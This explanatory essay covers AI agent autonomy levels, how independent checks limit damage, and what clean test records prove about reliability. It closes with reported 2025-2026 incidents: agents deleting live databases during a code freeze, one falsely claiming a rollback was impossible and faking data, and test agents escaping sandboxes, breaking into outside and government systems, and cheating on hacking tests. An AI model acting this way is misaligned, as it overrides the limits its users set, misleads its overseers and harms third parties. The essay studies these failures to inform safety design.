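| The agent's position | Chance that nothing stops a mistake | Databases lost per year | Expected loss per year |
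|---|---|---|---|
| It only advises, and an employee investigates and deletes by hand | 5% | 5 | $250,000 |
| It deletes after an employee clicks "approve" | 10% | 10 | $500,000 |
| It deletes, but a separate program blocks the deletion of any database in recent use | 1% | 1 | $50,000 |
| It deletes alone, and nobody can undo it | 100% | 100 | $5,000,000 |

The agent is equally good in all four positions, but the expected loss varies by a factor of 100. The employee's figures fit the Air Force rules, which put human error in safety-critical work at between 0.1% and 10%. Analysts at the test center who rely on a person as a main safeguard must rate an accident as at least "occasional", roughly one in every 100 to 999 cycles.

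In this example, the agent with the blocking program has more autonomy than the one that waits for approval, but it does a tenth of the damage because the program is assumed to miss fewer mistakes than the employee does. If the program were badly written, its agent could do more damage than the other one. For a similar reason, the military standard ranks engineered safeguards above warnings, and warnings above training and procedures such as an approval click. Under the standard, engineers should avoid using training or procedures as the only protection against a critical or catastrophic accident.

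If the company removes the blocking program, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $5 million, even though the agent hasn't changed. Removing a check multiplies the harm by one divided by the check's failure rate, so removing a better check causes a bigger increase. A good check also hides the agent's mistakes from anyone who counts only the damage. A manager who sees one lost database a year might conclude that the agent hardly ever errs and that the blocking program is a waste of money. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 hid a deadly error in much the same way.

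Removing an approval step can also increase the number of actions. If employees have time to approve only 10,000 deletions a year, an agent working alone might make 100,000. At the same error rate, it would destroy 1,000 databases, for an expected loss of $50 million, 100 times as much as with approval.

Adding a second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If the employee and the blocking program miss mistakes independently, together they miss 10% of 1%, or one mistake in a thousand, and the expected loss falls to $5,000 a year. But an employee who knows about the program may approve anything it hasn't blocked. Then the expected loss stays at $50,000 a year, and the company also pays for the employee's time.

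Finally, suppose the agent works alone but can only move databases to an archive, where they stay for a year. Restoring one costs $100 of someone's time. All 100 mistakes go through, and the company loses $10,000, less than in any of the four positions in the table. The agent is fully autonomous, but each mistake is less severe because the database can be restored. The approval step instead made a loss less likely.

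This holds only if the archive works. If one restoration in a hundred fails, the expected loss rises to about $60,000, and the worst credible result of a single mistake is again the permanent loss of a database. If the agent has permission to empty the archive, the archive may offer no protection. An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time and the agent can't disable the means of reversing it.

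The formula needs an error rate, which the Department of Defense says nobody can get from past records. But doubling the agent's error rate would double the loss in all four positions, so their order doesn't depend on it. The military matrix similarly leaves out the error rate. It uses control categories to represent the chance that nothing stops a mistake, and severity classes to represent the loss.

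A more serious weakness is that the formula gives an average and treats mistakes as separate events. A requirements flaw can produce the same mistake repeatedly, as MCAS did after one false reading. If the agent had a wrong rule for what counts as "unused", it might delete every active database in one afternoon, and the company might not survive even if the average were low. The formula also treats the check's failure rate as fixed, but the rate can rise when employees get tired or if the agent finds a way around the check.

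### Scales of autonomy for AI agents

Most published scales for AI agents describe how much the agent does without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

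Other scales start from the tasks a system can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale that runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do every task without oversight. Mirsky adapted a scale for self-driving vehicles in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), with levels from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy in all conditions.

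In the formula, these levels mostly concern the chance that someone stops a mistake, and they indicate little about the loss if nobody does. For example, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, which is enough access to do real damage. It rated them only L2 on Mirsky's scale because they couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. An L3 agent would notice and hand the task back to a person, so it would probably be safer than an L2 agent with the same access.

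*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes the more common view that risk increases with autonomy because people cede more control. That is right when everything else is equal, as the deletion example shows when the blocking program is removed. Greater autonomy may also come with other risks, since people who give an agent more freedom often want it to do more and so give it more access. But the archive example shows that risk doesn't have to increase with autonomy, and a company can deliberately prevent it from doing so.

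Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its abilities, tools and surroundings. They think full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. However, an agent's level doesn't reflect any of this. Someone who knows only that an agent is at the approver level can't tell whether it books meeting rooms or runs a chemical plant.

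*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, comes closer to the safety engineers' approach. It rates what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate five-level scales. Ability sets an upper limit, and the company chooses the permitted level by considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. At the middle level of permission, the agent may act only if a person approves, the action is reversible, or there is some other way to limit the damage. A coding agent can meet the reversibility condition by saving its changes to a version-control system, which keeps the earlier versions, but an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process can't rely on reversal.

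The company applied this to two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps, because a bad repair can corrupt data further along. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of taking some actions under supervision, but the company allows it only to give advice, because a wrong recommendation could lead to the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well, which is hard to undo.

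These are sensible decisions, but Zheng and colleagues report no accident figures that would show whether the levels prevent harm. They also describe reversibility as decreasing when autonomy increases, though a designer can often choose the two separately. The key question in their procedure is whether the risk is acceptable, which the reader must answer using the company's existing risk questionnaire. The scale therefore does not include the severity classes, and another organization would have to supply its own.

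None of these scales uses the number of actions to set the level, even though an agent may act thousands of times in the hours before anyone looks. They also don't grade how independent a check is. Because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, an agent could get the same level whether a copy of the same model approves its work or a separate program checks it. Most measurements of autonomy also rely on benchmarks of ability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A benchmark score may help someone estimate how often an agent is wrong, but it doesn't show what the agent can access with its passwords.

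Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for each agent that would also take its access into account. An outside body would issue the certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate. It would be valid only for a particular set of tools and a particular environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool that could change a database, the developer would have to apply again, even if the user's role stayed the same.

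## Can testing or a good record show that the remaining bugs are safe?

The normal-technology view relies on organizations testing a system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that they reject a badly behaved system while its mistakes still do little harm.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how self-driving cars developed gradually. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed a similar process in a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that cautious companies did better in the market. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But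 Uber sold the unit only after one of its cars had killed a woman in Arizona.

The argument works well for faults that show up often. Suppose the paperclip robot takes its instructions too literally on one errand in ten. The chance that it completes 50 trial errands without an incident is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If the fault appears on only one errand in 10,000, the robot passes the same trial 99.5% of the time. So a trial catches frequent faults but can miss a rare one, even if it is severe. A system that behaves better when it recognizes a test can also pass.

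The essay also describes software that the health-records company Epic sells to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In old records that input revealed the diagnosis, but a prediction is useless if it comes only after the doctor has diagnosed sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why institutions are slow to adopt complex AI for important decisions. That is a fair point, but hospitals were already using this tool on patients.

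### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean record is very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of *p*. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

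**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure. It is the highest rate that is still plausible given that record, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero.

The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first overdose there. That record put an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6% per patient, on the risk of an overdose. At that rate the clinic would overdose about three of its next 500 patients, and it overdosed two within three weeks. Counting each patient's several sessions separately doesn't lower the bound per patient. With 20 sessions per patient, for example, the bound would be 0.03% per session, which still adds up to 0.6% per patient.

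The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. At Tyler, the error depended on how quickly the operator typed. Operators usually get faster with practice, so the risk may well have been rising while the clinic's clean record grew longer.

### A billion hours

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner also has many systems that could each cause such a failure.

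By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many hours. The 737 MAX fleet flew 118,000 hours in its first year, before either crash. Applied to that record, the rule gives an upper bound of about one crash in 39,000 hours, which is roughly 25,000 times the target rate.

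Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

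Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. In the first, programmers fix each bug as it appears and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. One program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

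Later bugs take longer to find because the ones that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the one it fixes.

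The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers rely on similar arithmetic for spare hardware. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found that multiple versions failed on the same run far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together would require the same impossibly long test.

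Highly reliable software can still exist. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new product will do as well. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Anyone who claims much more after a short test must be relying on other evidence.

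That evidence could come from the developer's methods, but past success with a method supports only modest confidence. If a company's last ten projects all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own. Mathematical proof can support more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. A proof that MCAS followed its detailed rules also wouldn't have shown that the rules were safe.

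Both papers are more than thirty years old, and computers can now simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this but stand by their basic message. Once long tests are practical, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test program can recognize a wrong answer. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS were unrealistic because they left out the alarms that a broken sensor sets off. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that all software has the same limit, because a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

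*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level but also recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### AECL's calculated risks

AECL calculated the Therac-25's risks in March 1983. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced the programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It counted only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbances. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but did not justify either number. If the second number was a probability per treatment, AECL would have needed 750 million treatments without a failure to support it.

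After the Hamilton overdose, which AECL blamed on a faulty switch, the company changed how the machine read its switches. It told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident. Four more patients received overdoses after Hamilton. Even perfect switches would remove only the risk that comes from switches, so if switches had caused half the overdoses, perfect ones would have made the machine only twice as safe.

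Leveson believes that AECL's mistake is common. In every software-related accident she studied, a risk assessment had helped persuade decision makers beforehand that the accident couldn't happen. But she studied only accidents, so her sample can't show how often such assessments are right. She also argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, and that engineers who knew enough about it to do so could fix it. This argument is stronger, because AECL's figures left out the faults that injured patients.

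She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety program, which doesn't allow predicted probabilities and accepts only evidence that people can verify. By 2017 the program had lost no submarine in 54 years, whereas the Navy had previously lost one every three years on average. At the old rate it would have lost 18, so the improvement was almost certainly real. But by the 3/*n* rule, the record is still consistent with a rate as high as one loss every 18 years. It takes a much longer clean record to show that something is very safe than to show that it has become safer.

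Littlewood and Strigini disagree with people who want to abandon probabilities altogether. They acknowledge that engineers can be tempted to deceive themselves with numbers, but argue that honest calculations can also reveal how little anyone knows about a system before it goes into use. For example, the 3/*n* rule would have shown AECL's hospital customers how few treatments the company's figures were based on.

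### A record made behind a safeguard

Organizations that extend a system's access in stages usually supervise it most closely at the beginning. This makes the early record hard to interpret.

Suppose the database agent from the earlier example makes 10,000 deletions, with the separate blocking program checking each one, and the company loses nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, at most 0.03% of deletions end in a loss. But a loss requires two failures: the agent must pick the wrong database, and the blocking program must miss the mistake. If the program misses 1% of mistakes, the agent could be picking the wrong database 3% of the time and still have this record. Without the blocking program, it would then delete about 300 wrong databases in the next 10,000 deletions.

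In general, if a check misses a fraction *q* of mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate of the software it checks is 3/(*nq*). We can therefore learn less about the software from a clean record when the check is better. The company can avoid this problem by counting the deletions that the program blocks. If the agent had been wrong 3% of the time, the program would have blocked almost 300 deletions, and a manager who read the log would keep the program.

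A record can also become irrelevant when the software's environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini write that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that engineers don't know how to convert a result from one environment to another. A Patriot battery's record from runs of a few hours would have revealed little about a run of 100 hours. Leveson warns that many people assume reused software is safe because others have used it so much. Giving an AI agent a new tool can make the problem worse, because even an agent that has read a million emails without incident has no record of sending them when it first gets that ability.

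### How reliable are AI agents?

The best available measurements come from a Princeton team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that most tests report only how often an agent succeeds, although two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them in twelve ways:

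| Dimension | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
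| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working through files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. The agents attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

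Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The agents handled broken tools well but were often sensitive to wording.

In the latest scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. Whether the difference in reliability is small depends partly on the scale. The most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, which is less than half the least reliable agent's shortfall of 0.31.

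An agent can get a high score for consistency by failing consistently. For each task, the team calculates (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes because it fails so consistently.

The most accurate agent has a different weakness. In random pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. So a company couldn't make this agent safe by having employees review only the answers it is unsure about.

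Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Even the separate safety score can look too reassuring. The agent with the second-highest overall reliability broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with violations of roughly medium severity on average. It still scores 0.97 for safety because the formula multiplies frequency by severity. The team lists the use of another AI model to judge the violations as a limitation.

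The figures are better than those in the first version of the study, which reported consistent outcomes of 30% to 75%. Outside readers noticed that the original formula scored a task as zero unless all five runs agreed. The corrected scores, which include newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that the GAIA agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone to websites that published them. After the team blocked these routes, accuracy still rose faster than reliability.

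*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of their study, explains how they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The diminishing returns that Littlewood and Strigini found support this view, although that finding came from programmers fixing one bug at a time, while AI companies can train a whole new model. The study of agents also doesn't cover any model released after May 2026.

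The post also considers whether accuracy could become so high that the other dimensions stop mattering, and suggests that this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for autonomous agents in high-stakes settings. By the 3/*n* rule, showing such accuracy would take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. A perfect score in all 130 runs on τ-bench would still leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate, and five runs of one task are weaker evidence than single runs of five different tasks.

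Even this arithmetic is optimistic for AI agents. Engineers normally calculate reliability for a known mix of tasks under known conditions, and they agree on what counts as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that none of this holds for agents. An agent may come across any web page or instruction, and it can reach the right result by an unsafe route. They also warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user doesn't want.

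### Asking less of the tests

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these limits and still defend gradual adoption. Nobody has to prove that an agent fails less than once in a billion actions if other safeguards keep its failures from doing much harm.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest designing the surroundings so that they don't depend on near-perfect software. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower failure rate, separate protection had to provide it. Showing that software meets the 1-in-10,000 level takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and a good simulator can generate that many.

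The same approach can work for an AI agent. Suppose a company can tolerate one harmful action in a million. An agent working alone would have to complete about 3 million actions without a failure to show that it meets this standard. If an independent check misses only one mistake in 1,000, the agent can be wrong up to once in 1,000 actions. The company then needs only about 3,000 tests without a failure for the agent and another 3,000 for the check. But this doesn't work if the agent and the check tend to fail on the same cases, as the program versions did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A simple program that enforces a spending limit is more likely to avoid this problem than a second copy of the agent's model.

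Releasing the agent in stages also helps. After *n* actions without a failure, the worst plausible rate would produce about three failures in the next *n*. Before doubling the number of actions, the company can ask whether it could accept three failures. It easily could if the agent only moves databases to an archive, but an airline or a radiation clinic could not. Littlewood and Strigini allow that society might accept less strict requirements for some systems early in their working lives, but they treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

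Stages help only if somebody recognizes the failures, which AECL and the clinics did not do after the first Therac-25 overdoses. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies report and investigate incidents, repeat their tests as conditions change, and set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment. They would demand more of an agent that acts alone than of one whose work a person reviews. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work unsupervised.

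Limiting the agent to reversible actions makes the early stages safer and lets the company count the agent's mistakes. Each archived database that employees have to restore is one mistake, so the company can learn the agent's error rate before deciding whether to allow permanent deletion.

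## What harm have AI agents' errors done as agents were given more access?

From July 2025 to October 2026, AI agents deleted companies' databases, interrupted a cloud service and broke into other organizations' computers, with no attacker directing them. The known losses are data, working time and confidential information. Some of these agents misused access their users had given them, and others reached systems nobody had meant them to use.

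### Deletions with the user's permission

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent could edit his project's code and its live database, which held the real records. Lemkin had ordered a "code freeze", during which nothing was to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway and made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

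Nothing stopped the deletion, and the agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. This was false, and he recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit keeps backups that users can restore with one click, according to NDTV. Replit also began automatically separating the database that developers experiment on from the live one. Unlike Lemkin's code freeze, which was only an instruction, this separation protects the live data even if the agent disobeys.

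The Financial Times, as summarized by Reuters, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let the company's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted for 13 hours a system that customers used. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

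In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an Amazon spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless its users configure it differently. But according to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

A tool's default setting is therefore a poor guide to how much autonomy people grant it in practice. Accident reports aren't much better, because people don't write them when an unsupervised agent does no damage. The reports show that some users give agents access to live systems without an effective check on their actions, but not how many users do.

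More deletions followed in 2026. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). In July, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), who treats the case as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted permissions in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

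In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and the show's makers lost "hundreds of days" of work, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

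A nine-second deletion takes about as long as one full MCAS movement. A developer who looks at an agent's output only occasionally has no realistic chance of stopping the deletion, even with a stop button on the screen. Protecting the data requires a check that blocks the command before it runs or a backup the agent can't reach.

### Agents that left their test environments

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had much less permission than Lemkin's agent. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access, but they could install software from an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned this service into a message board and exploited flaws in it to get online.

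Once online, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test data to a public page. They later gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. On July 19, 54 days after an agent first got online, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. One team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp how significant it was. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

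The agents had been looking for solutions to a very hard hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already gotten the correct answers by cheating. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

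After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had entered the systems of a total of three real organizations. Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

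The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it took for its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude used to go further into its systems. The site's own defenses removed the code after about an hour.
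- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it had concluded that the target was real.

Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the code would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Like MCAS, it acted on false information. But MCAS had no way to detect that its sensor was wrong, while Claude had plenty of evidence that its instructions were mistaken, and one of the three models stopped because of that evidence.

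OpenAI's agents also entered Australian government systems, though in these cases no one had asked them to hack anything. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that on June 18, an agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurer. The agent accessed aggregate health figures and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

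OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified Australian officials on September 10, 84 days after it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) covers this case and a second one, in which an agent obtained unpublished summary statistics on fires from a state parks service. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI apologized for the breaches and its slow response.

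By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organizations about its agents' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had only posted material on other people's websites, which the owners might have to clean up. OpenAI calls this "agent spam". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that other agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

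### User error, operational failure or misalignment?

In most of these cases, an agent did something wrong and something around it also failed. The companies differ on which they call the cause.

| Case | What the agent did wrong | What failed around it | What the company called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted live data during a code freeze | Nothing separated test data from live data | An unacceptable act that should not be possible |
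| Amazon | Reportedly deleted an environment to rebuild it | An engineer's permissions were too broad | User error, "not AI" |
| Anthropic | Attacked real companies, in one case knowingly | The test environment had an open internet connection | Closer to an operational failure than to misalignment |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broke into other systems to look for answers | The sandbox had flaws, and the usual monitoring was off | A security issue at first, misalignment later |
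| OpenAI, Australia | Went beyond what the websites offered the public | OpenAI has described no particular failure | Misaligned activity |

Amazon made the strongest denial, calling AI's involvement a coincidence and saying that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right that anyone with too much access can delete the wrong thing, but an ordinary script deletes what its author wrote it to delete. If the Financial Times is right, the engineers left the choice of method to Kiro, and Kiro chose deletion. Either narrower permissions or a better choice by the agent would have prevented the interruption. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to stress the permissions.

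Anthropic's label fits its research model well, because that model was misinformed and stopped when it found out, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognizing that the company was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic concedes that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure and that Mythos 5 did not behave ideally.

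OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later found that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. This reclassification didn't change the facts of the break-in or the damage to Hugging Face.

Like "bug" and "rogue", these labels are of little help in judging the harm. OpenAI classifies a query that returned some unpublished fire statistics as misalignment, while Amazon classifies a 13-hour interruption as user error.

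### Did severity follow access?

How much the owners lost in the deletions depended heavily on what they could restore from backups. The Swedish television producers, Lemkin and the developer using Claude Opus 5 had all given an agent similar access to live data. Lemkin got his data back, the developer recovered part, and the producers reportedly lost a season of television. If "hundreds of days" means 300 and a day's work costs $500, the producers lost $150,000, which is "marginal" on the US military's scale. The time Lemkin lost was probably "negligible" on the same scale.

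The break-ins complicate the advice to rate an agent's risk by the worst command its passwords and permissions allow. OpenAI's test agents would have been rated nearly harmless, since they were supposed to work in a closed sandbox and install a few software packages, but they gained the rest of their access by breaking in. For agents that can find unknown security flaws, a realistic rating has to include whatever they could reach by exploiting the systems they touch. Kiro's permissions, by contrast, accurately described what it could do.

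The agents also did far less damage than their access allowed. They had administrator-level control of several Hugging Face clusters and used it to search for test answers. These accounts don't describe any agent setting out to destroy anything, which is somewhat reassuring, but Lemkin's agent harmed him without trying to. The same kind of careless deletion by an agent with control of a hosting company's servers could hurt thousands of customers at once, so the Hugging Face break-in was more severe than the actual damage suggests.

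Harm also appears to have spread over time. The Replit agent affected one entrepreneur's project in July 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI was notifying dozens of organizations. It is unclear from these cases how much wider access contributed, because the models had also become more capable, companies were running far more of them, and after July 2026 companies were searching old records for problems.

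An experiment that OpenAI ran after the break-in comes closer. It measured how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking test. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that normally surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. So the surroundings clearly matter a great deal, even for a model that someone has asked to hack. But the experiment measured how often the model misbehaved, not how much harm it did. Some of the added protection was also just instructions, like Lemkin's code freeze, and instructions work only if the model follows them.

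Anthropic found unauthorized entries in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked them. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both companies had these protections but had left them off or incomplete in testing, partly to measure what the models could do without them. The unauthorized entries were rare and a company can fix these gaps quickly, so there is good reason for calm. But the low rate of harm in public products depends on someone keeping the safeguards on.

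### What the public hears about

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would voluntarily disclose misbehavior. It came with six reports of cases from the previous six months. Ten days later, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public.

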